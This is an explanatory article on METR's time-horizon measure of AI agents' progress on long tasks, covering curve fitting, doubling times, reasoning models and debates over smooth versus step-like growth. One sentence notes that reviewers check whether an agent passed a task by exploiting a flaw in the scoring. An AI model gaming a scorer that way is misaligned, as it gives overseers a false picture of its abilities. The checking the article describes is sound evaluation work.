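# Smooth or step-like growth in AI performance on long tasks, and what reasoning models do to the trend

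## What is measured on long tasks, and what the dispute is about

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper's main finding was that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

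Researchers and Wall Street investors were soon studying the chart of that finding for signs that the AI boom was tapering off or speeding up, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. The dispute is mainly about how the line rises. It may be rising steadily, it may have steepened, or it may have jumped once after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning model", a kind of AI that does far more computation before it answers.

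### From task runs to a time horizon

METR wanted a scale with no upper limit. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions scored in per cent, so no model can score above 100%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024 every frontier model (a model that was the best measured at its release) has scored between 88% and 93%, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Testers then move to a harder benchmark, and there is no obvious way to compare the new scores with the old.

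To get round this, METR sorted tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's paper, gives examples. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Writing a Python script that converts data from one format to another, when the programmer has to work out the rules from example files, takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics chip, takes eight hours.

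To measure task length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average that is less affected by one very slow person, and uses estimates where it has no usable timings. Because the professionals are new to each task, METR advises in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running results, thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for somebody who already knows the project. A task must also be one connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

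METR then has an AI agent (a model plus the software that lets it run commands and see the results) attempt the same tasks several times each, and scores each attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a falling logistic curve, called the success curve, to these results. The curve estimates the model's chance of success at any task length, and the time horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

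The human hours measure only how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about four minutes. The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes, and the revision added OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Lee reports that by February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. All of these figures come from technical tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned that the study left out the kinds of problems that models of the time struggled with, so a 50-minute horizon on code does not guarantee the same horizon on other work.

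### What a straight line on the chart means

An increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is 3,300-fold, or nearly twelve doublings. On a chart 110 millimetres tall with a linear scale of one millimetre per minute, GPT-2 would sit a thirtieth of a millimetre above the bottom and GPT-4 four millimetres, so six years of progress would look like a flat line followed by a spike. METR therefore draws the vertical axis on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. If a log chart of the same height starts at GPT-2, going from two seconds to four takes up a little over nine millimetres, as does going from 55 minutes to 110.

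Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months, then after t months it is h₀ × 2^(t/D). Its logarithm to base 2 is log₂ h₀ + t/D, which is a straight line with slope 1/D. A shorter doubling time gives a steeper line, and a doubling time that keeps shrinking gives a curve that bends upwards. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months.

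METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, use "linear" and "exponential" differently. When METR rejects a "linear" fit, it means growth by the same number of minutes each year, which the data plainly do not show. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before fitting anything. Its "linear" trend is therefore METR's exponential one, and its "exponential" curve is growth whose doubling time keeps getting shorter.

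### One model's failures and the trend across models

The question of whether AI progress on long tasks is smooth can mean two things. The first is whether a single model's success rate falls gradually or abruptly as tasks get longer. The second is whether the performance of the best available models rises at a steady pace over the years.

METR reported in March 2025 that the models of the day succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. A single model's success rate therefore falls gradually, over a sixtyfold range of task lengths. But that rate is an average over many tasks, and the change can be much more abrupt on individual tasks. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on roughly a third of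 them, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run only on the rest.

None of that settles how performance changes over time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians who reworked METR's data, point out that release dates aren't used to estimate a model's horizon, only to plot the results. Horizons could rise steadily from one release to the next even if each model fails abruptly as tasks get longer, or make a large jump even if each model fails gradually.

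The two questions overlap at one point, which is probably why people confuse them. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. By their estimate, raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on the chart. So a modest gain in ability can produce a leap in the trend if it crosses a range of tasks of similar difficulty. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further, arguing that no available scale for AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, and that without one nobody can say whether capability itself grows exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian claim less and do not challenge the exponential growth in measured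 horizons.

### A steady line, a slope change and a step

The invented horizons below, in minutes, all start at 1 and all reach 256 four years later.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5, if the pattern holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady line | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Slope change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 128 | 256 | 512 |

In the steady row, the horizon doubles every six months throughout. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate. In that row, the horizon doubles every 12 months for two years and every four months from then on. A step is a one-time rise in the level of the trend, after which the old rate may resume. In the step row, the horizon doubles every 12 months throughout, with an additional 16-fold increase during the third year.

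Calculated from the endpoints alone, the horizon doubles every six months in all three cases, but the forecasts soon differ. A year later, the horizon is eight and a half hours after a step and 34 hours after a slope change, and a year after that the gap is sixteenfold. Among the years already measured, these two cases differ only in the third, when the horizon is 128 minutes with a step and 32 with a slope change. Measurement uncertainty can easily hide a fourfold difference. Lee notes, for example, that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66.

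Real data are messier than the table in other ways. A trend can take a step and change slope at once. The frontier also moves only when a developer releases a better model, so every series rises in jumps when viewed closely. A step in the sense used here has to stand out from the ordinary jumps between releases.

Forecasts depend more on how fast the horizons grow than on their measured length. METR calculated that if all its horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which AI reaches a given task length would shift by only about two years. Fitting the trend line only to models from 2024 and 2025, instead of all models since 2019, moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

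### Why reasoning models complicate the line

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The training is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the developer's software rewards the good ones. For years, users had prompted older models to write out their steps, but training a model to do it well was new.

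OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a 2024 exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, while the full o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Accuracy rose with more training and with more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Researchers often measure inference compute in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program re-ranked 1,000 attempts. The same model produced all three scores, so a reasoning model's score means little unless one knows how much computation it used.

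This is awkward for a chart that starts with GPT-2. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein explained that GPT-2 fails completely in the agent set-up METR uses for recent models, so METR had to test it another way. One reasonable option, Rein said, is to look at which of the listed answers GPT-2 rates as most likely. Recent models could use something like 8 million tokens on a task, running experiments and revising as they went. The argument for still using a single line is that METR devised the measure to compare systems this far apart, and that a finished eight-hour task counts the same however the system completed it.

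The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the recent improvement comes mostly from using more computation when models are run. If so, the later points on the trend partly reflect higher spending, not only better models. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* responds that longer tasks naturally take more computation, just as longer jobs cost more in wages. It separates this from cases where a new model does better mainly because it can use more computation relative to what a human would cost, and tentatively suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was not of that kind. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that write out reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, which makes it hard to attribute a change in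 the trend to any one of them.

### The main positions

METR's original reading was a steady exponential, with one doubling time of about seven months covering everything from GPT-2 onwards.

A second camp holds that growth has been faster since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves. In the AXRP interview, Rein's best guess, given with very low confidence, was that growth was still exponential, with a doubling time of four months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a different measure, which scores models across many benchmarks at once, and also found that progress sped up, becoming 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. That was five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models may not explain the whole change.

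Others accept the speed-up but consider it a one-time gain that will fade. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers could no longer scale it up cheaply. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the underlying model's ability and may itself level off.

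Some say there is too little data to tell. Ge and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and Rein called it "pretty sketchy" to fit bent lines to 10 or 15 points. The answer can still depend on which models are included. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discussed METR's study of progress at Anthropic. He wrote that one could make a case from the public models alone for a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that this reading no longer held once the company's unreleased models were added, because the pace itself had picked up.

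## How success falls as tasks get longer

Each point on METR's chart summarizes a thousand or more runs as one number. To calculate it, METR assumes that every doubling of task length lowers a model's chances of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. This assumption is roughly right over the full range of METR's software tasks but wrong between two and 30 minutes, which affects how to read the progress of 2023 and 2024. In some other kinds of work, length hardly affects the chances of success.

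### From runs to a horizon

People and AI agents attempt each task in the same set-up, with written instructions, a place to submit the result and a program that scores it. Timing the people is expensive. For the longer tasks in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts and counted only the 286 successful ones. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The human times are also noisy, but *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for the noise changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

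The AI agent then attempts each task about eight times. Many tasks are pass-or-fail. For those with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On its eight-hour machine-learning problems, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check suspicious attempts in case the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

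To each model's passes and failures, METR fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)

where t is the task length in minutes and p is the chance of success. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a model that passes four times for every failure has odds of 4. The number a reflects how able the model is, and b how steeply its odds fall. Each doubling of t takes b off the (natural) logarithm of the odds. METR's software looks for the a and b that make the observed results most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

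At the 50% horizon, the odds of success are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. At the 80% horizon, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.386, so log₂(t) = (a − 1.386)/b.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope b of roughly 0.6 on its software tasks. A hypothetical model with that slope and an a of 3.6 would have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, since log₂(t) = 3.6/0.6 = 6. Its 80% horizon would be 13 minutes, about a fifth as long, since log₂(t) = (3.6 − 1.386)/0.6 = 3.69.

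| Task length (minutes) | 4 | 13 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

This model's chance of success falls slowly, from 90% on five-minute tasks to 10% on tasks of thirteen and a half hours, a 160-fold increase in length. If the slope were twice as steep and the 50% horizon were the same, the 80% horizon would be 29 minutes instead of 13.

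### What two numbers cannot capture

Since the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model's results on very easy tasks affect the estimate of what it can do on very hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed some runs on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry changed the data so that the model passed all of those runs, and its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved.

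This happens because the fit is very sensitive to unexpected results. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success counts more than twice as heavily against that curve as a failure where it predicts 95%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 80% at a shorter task length. For a model that passes most of the suite, the flatter curve also falls to 50% at a longer task length, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve there. Without the easy failures, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

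A sharp drop in success can distort the curve too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The December 2025 online essay *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model failing every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. The reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. One of the simplest, the same logistic curve with a single slope b for all models, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

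If all models' success curves have the same slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so both must grow at the same rate. The two horizons are not independent even if each model has its own slope. METR concedes that a model can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at very hard tasks (*Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, 2026). Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. Because the two horizons are linked, this agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would be.

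### The flat region between two and 30 minutes

All these versions of the logistic curve keep METR's assumption that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped it. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, using the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ − b f(log₂ t)

Here aⱼ is the ability of AI j, and all the AIs share the slope b. The new part is f, a spline, which is a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can bend to fit the data but never goes down. All 26 AIs share one f, so it gives a single conversion from human time to difficulty for AI. METR had tried splines without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

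Nguyen and Fithian also built a fuller model using item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. In this model, each task has its own difficulty, which may be higher or lower than its length suggests.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits its own training data better, so the authors tested both models by cross-validation. They split the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the AIs' results on each group using models fitted to the other four. Both models beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. These combinations overlap a good deal, so they shouldn't count as 12 independent results. For most individual AIs the improvement is within the margin of error, and for the strongest AIs the old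 and new curves nearly coincide. Much of the gain comes from AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. As an invented example, suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of task length, except between two and 32 minutes, where it rises by only a quarter of a unit per doubling. One unit of ability then raises a model's horizon from two minutes to 32, a factor of 16, but the next unit only doubles it to 64 minutes. If b is 0.6, each unit raises the model's success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks at its old horizon. This is why raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is so much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 300.

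Many of the models of 2023 and 2024 fall in this region, starting with GPT-4. According to Lee, o1 was already beyond it in December 2024, with a horizon of about 40 minutes. For models between GPT-4 and o1, a jump in the horizon is poor evidence of a jump in ability. In Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, an AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates at every task length they checked, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Small errors also matter more in this region because the success curve is almost level, so a slight change in the success rate greatly shifts the point where the curve crosses 50%. For six AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

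METR's trend still holds almost unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' abilities directly, without converting them into minutes. They rescaled the abilities with two constants, which can shift and stretch a series but cannot straighten a bend in it. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), while their own corrected horizons matched less well. Their explanation is that each ability estimate draws on an AI's results across the whole suite, while the flat region affects only part of it, so METR's straight line was close enough overall.

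On this reading, METR's chart shows the models' relative abilities well, though the task lengths on its vertical axis are somewhat inaccurate. GPT-4-era models are in about the right place relative to the others, but the lengths shown for them are not quite those at which they succeed half the time. So the flat region cannot have produced METR's rising line. It also can't do much to explain away a faster rise after 2024, because the ability scores follow METR's points in that period too.

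Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth so far, but they worry more about what comes next. Beyond the 30 hours the suite covers, f might flatten again or steepen, and a straight-line fit would not reveal the change. A forecast of month-long horizons assumes each further doubling will be about as hard as the earlier ones.

### Near all-or-nothing results on single tasks

A 50% success rate on hour-long tasks could mean that a model passes each task in half its runs, or that it always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others. The success curve averages over tasks, so it would be the same in both cases.

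Repeated runs of an AI on the same task can distinguish the two. Nguyen and Fithian grouped each AI's runs by task and found that in 83% of the groups, all the runs ended the same way. If the runs were independent, with the chances of success given by the logistic curve, about 60% of the groups would be unanimous, mostly on tasks far too easy or far too hard for the AI.

The contrast is sharper near GPT-5's horizon, where the model always passed or always failed about two-thirds of tasks, according to METR's figures. If each run independently had a 50% chance of success, eight runs of a task would all have the same result less than 1% of the time.

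Part of the reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. Different models also have different strengths and weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra agreement between a model's runs on the same task, even after accounting for the model's ability and the task's difficulty.

A smooth success curve can therefore come from averaging many tasks whose individual success rates each change in an almost step-like way. As models improve, they may go from nearly always failing a given task to nearly always passing it within a release or two. But these jumps are spread over a wide range of task lengths, so the average changes gradually.

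In Barry's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one machine-learning research task, from 25% to 100% on another, and from 0% to 83% on a task about recovering a formula from data. On a fourth task it stayed at 0%. All four are among the 34 tasks that METR has made public. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, almost entirely because of its results on five long research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and Barry suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

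This also changes how a horizon relates to reliability. If failures were pure chance, a model with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time, and a user who could recognise a good result would only need to try again. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, trying again doesn't help. Real tasks lie in between, but the 83% suggests that an 80% horizon is closer to the length at which a model can do four out of five tasks than to the length at which it will do any given task four times out of five.

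For the same reason, extra runs of the same task add little precision. Eight runs that all agree give hardly more information than one, so the accuracy of a horizon estimate depends mainly on how many different tasks the suite contains.

### Where human time predicts difficulty poorly

Among METR's tasks, the time a human needs is a good overall guide to how hard a task is for AI models. Kwa and colleagues found an R² of about 0.8 between success rates, averaged over all models, and the logarithm of human time. A time horizon is meaningful for other kinds of work only if this relationship holds there too.

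The same pattern seems to hold for research work inside an AI company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These rates give a slope of a little under 0.5 per doubling of task length, and the March rates, 23% and 13%, give about 0.7. Both are close to METR's 0.6. The kind of work made a bigger difference than a doubling of length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, although these kinds of task may also differ in length.

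METR checked nine sets of tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*. It considered a time horizon meaningless if most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. At METR's usual slope of 0.6, doubling the length multiplies them by 1.8. Competitive programming problems had an even steeper slope, probably because the long ones are also harder in other ways. On a set of difficult science questions, length mattered a good deal for the older GPT-4 Turbo and little for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

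Success on questions about videos depended only weakly on the video's length. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its score would drop below 50% only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. To check whether this was because long videos contain more irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions labelled with how much footage each answer required. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points each time the required footage doubled, and the margin of error included zero. METR explains that a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning.

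This is weaker evidence against human time than it may seem, because a person who can skip through an hour-long video may need only a few minutes to answer a question about it. METR could not find data on how long people take to do this. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job does not predict whether o1 can do it, but this too is weaker evidence than it may seem, because price is only a rough stand-in for hours of work.

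*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did measure task length in human time. It took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, and had 41 language models respond to examples of them. People with experience of the work said how long each task takes and rated the responses. A response passed if they thought a manager would accept it without edits. At an average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times longer lowered the rate by only 6.6 percentage points. At METR's slope of 0.6, the same change would lower it to 17%.

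In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of task length from zero. In the rest, a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points. Average success rates varied more widely across families, from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. In that last family, the study covered only tasks that a language model could help with.

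Some of this flatness may come from the method. Nobody timed the tasks, and errors in the stated times would flatten the curve, as would disagreements between raters. The tasks also called for a written response, whereas METR's agents have to complete a series of steps that depend on one another. Mixing strong and weak models could also flatten the curve, but the slope stayed just as flat when Mertens and colleagues adjusted for differences between models.

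The title of their paper refers to what a steep or a flat curve would mean for workers. If the curve is steep, an improving model goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to passing nearly all of them, like a wave breaking over that kind of work. If it is flat, success rates rise gradually at all lengths together, like a tide. Mertens and colleagues found the gradual pattern. The curve for frontier models from 2025 had almost the same slope as the curve for those from 2023 and 2024, but was higher throughout.

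The slope also affects how much improvement in success rate a doubling time represents. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's chart, even though success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. Their curve is so flat that a gain of two points at the 50% mark doubles that task length, compared with about 15 points on METR's tasks.

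## Why small gains in reliability become large gains in task length

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks. Suppose each step succeeds or fails independently, with probability q of success, and a single failure ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability qⁿ. At q = 0.99, this probability falls to a half after about 69 steps. Raising q by half a percentage point, to 0.995, doubles that length to about 138 steps.

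A model has a 50% chance of finishing a task of n = ln 0.5 / ln q steps, where q is its chance of getting each step right. When q is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the task length. In the invented series below, each model fails half as often per step as the one before.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
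|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% |
| Steps at which success falls to 50% | 17 | 34 | 69 | 138 | 277 |
| Success on a 100-step task | 2% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |

Progress would seem to be slowing on a benchmark of single steps, with gains of two points, then one, then a half, then a quarter, but the first three of those gains would take the same models from 2% to 61% on a benchmark of 100-step tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short-question benchmarks can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can finish is still growing exponentially.

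The horizon, meaning the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, grows exponentially only if the failure rate per step falls by the same fraction each year. If that fraction keeps rising, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. This happens when success per step rises by one percentage point a year, from 95% to 99%. Going from 5% failures to 4% removes a fifth of them, while going from 2% to 1% removes half. The horizon therefore goes from 14 steps to 17, 23, 34 and 69, and its annual growth increases from 26% in the first year to 101% in the last.

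On a log scale, the horizon therefore rises by as much as the failure rate falls. Compounding explains why the horizon in minutes grows so fast, but it can't by itself produce a bend or a step in METR's line. A one-time drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.25% would appear as a step of two doublings, and a lasting change in how fast the failure rate falls would change the line's slope.

### The earlier dispute over sudden abilities

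Researchers had already argued about this arithmetic before METR drew its chart. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones could not predict it. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores for the GPT-3 family stayed near zero while training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Safety researchers worried that a dangerous ability might arrive with just as little warning.

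In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. A five-digit answer earns a point only if all five digits are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, it scores about p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

They tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even small models that had appeared to score zero did slightly better than chance. They also looked at abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules, an exact match with the right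 answer and all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make small compounding gains look like a sudden ability. But they called this an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right.

Later work has given some support to each side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and found that their exam scores started to rise sharply only once their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The same was true of continuous scores, such as the probability a model assigned to the right answer. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objected that counting wrong tokens is a poor substitute for exact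 match, since the two correlate weakly and forecasting one does little to predict the other. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that were trained to add numbers, each from a different random starting point. Their results formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure, which thresholds in the scoring can't explain. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but not all.

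The point about scoring also applies to single long tasks. Under METR's pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that gets 95 steps out of 100 right may score no higher than one that gives up at the start. When a new model goes from always failing a task to always passing it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on one research task, the underlying improvement may have been gradual. The jump can still be real for a user, because a program with one broken part may be useless.

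This problem affects the time horizon much less. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about tasks of a fixed length, on which qⁿ concentrates most of the visible progress in a few releases. A time horizon lets the length vary, and in the table it doubles with every model. Whether the failure rate per step can itself drop suddenly is still an open question. The later studies of emergence suggest that it can, in which case the jump will appear on any scale.

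### A half-life for AI agents

METR's tasks don't come divided into steps of equal size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, got round this by using minutes of human work instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample falls with time:

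p = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task length and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a 16-hour one by treating it as two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

An agent with a half-life of h has a horizon of h × ln p / ln 0.5 at any success rate p. At 80%, this is 0.32 of the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour therefore has an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, a 90% horizon of nine minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. These horizons all grow at the same rate, so Ord's model also accounts for METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons double equally fast.

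Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the curve's 0.32, given the noise. Across all the models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, though, the ratio was nearer 0.2.

Ord said that a failure rate that systematically rises or falls during a task would be evidence against his view. People already seemed to be an exception. In METR's data, they succeeded at about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes. However, the figure also pools people of different ability, which alone would make the curve fall more slowly.

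In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a slightly more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

p = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

In the formula, s sets the scale and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. An agent with a k of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour would still succeed 10% of the time on tasks of seven and a half hours. If its failure rate were constant, its success rate would already be down to 10% on tasks of three hours and 20 minutes.

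As models improved, k hardly changed, and nearly all the progress came from s. So the argument that lower failure rates let models complete longer tasks still holds after the correction. Forecasts of highly reliable work are less certain, because the logistic and Weibull curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

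### A second test on Project Euler

The website Project Euler publishes maths problems that each have a single number as the answer. Solving one usually takes a mathematical insight and a short program. Holmes and Schmitt (*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, 2026) fitted both the constant-failure curve and METR's logistic curve to 3,840 attempts by 26 AI set-ups at 50 of these problems. They measured human time as the average of the five fastest solve times for each problem.

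The paper tested the constant failure rate by sorting the problems into six groups by human time and plotting the logarithm of each group's success rate, which should fall in a straight line if the failure rate is constant. Among the 22 set-ups with enough data, the median R² was 0.92. The fit was almost perfect for GPT-5.4, at 0.994, and poor for GPT-5.1, at 0.47, and the paper could not explain the difference. GPT-5.4's 50% horizon was nearly the same under both curves, at 4.1 hours with a constant failure rate and 4.3 hours with the logistic curve.

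However, a high R² is easy to get from six points. Holmes and Schmitt also had to leave out the groups in which a model solved nothing, where success had fallen furthest, because zero has no logarithm. Sorting the problems into five or eight groups instead of six changed GPT-5.4's half-life, which ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 hours.

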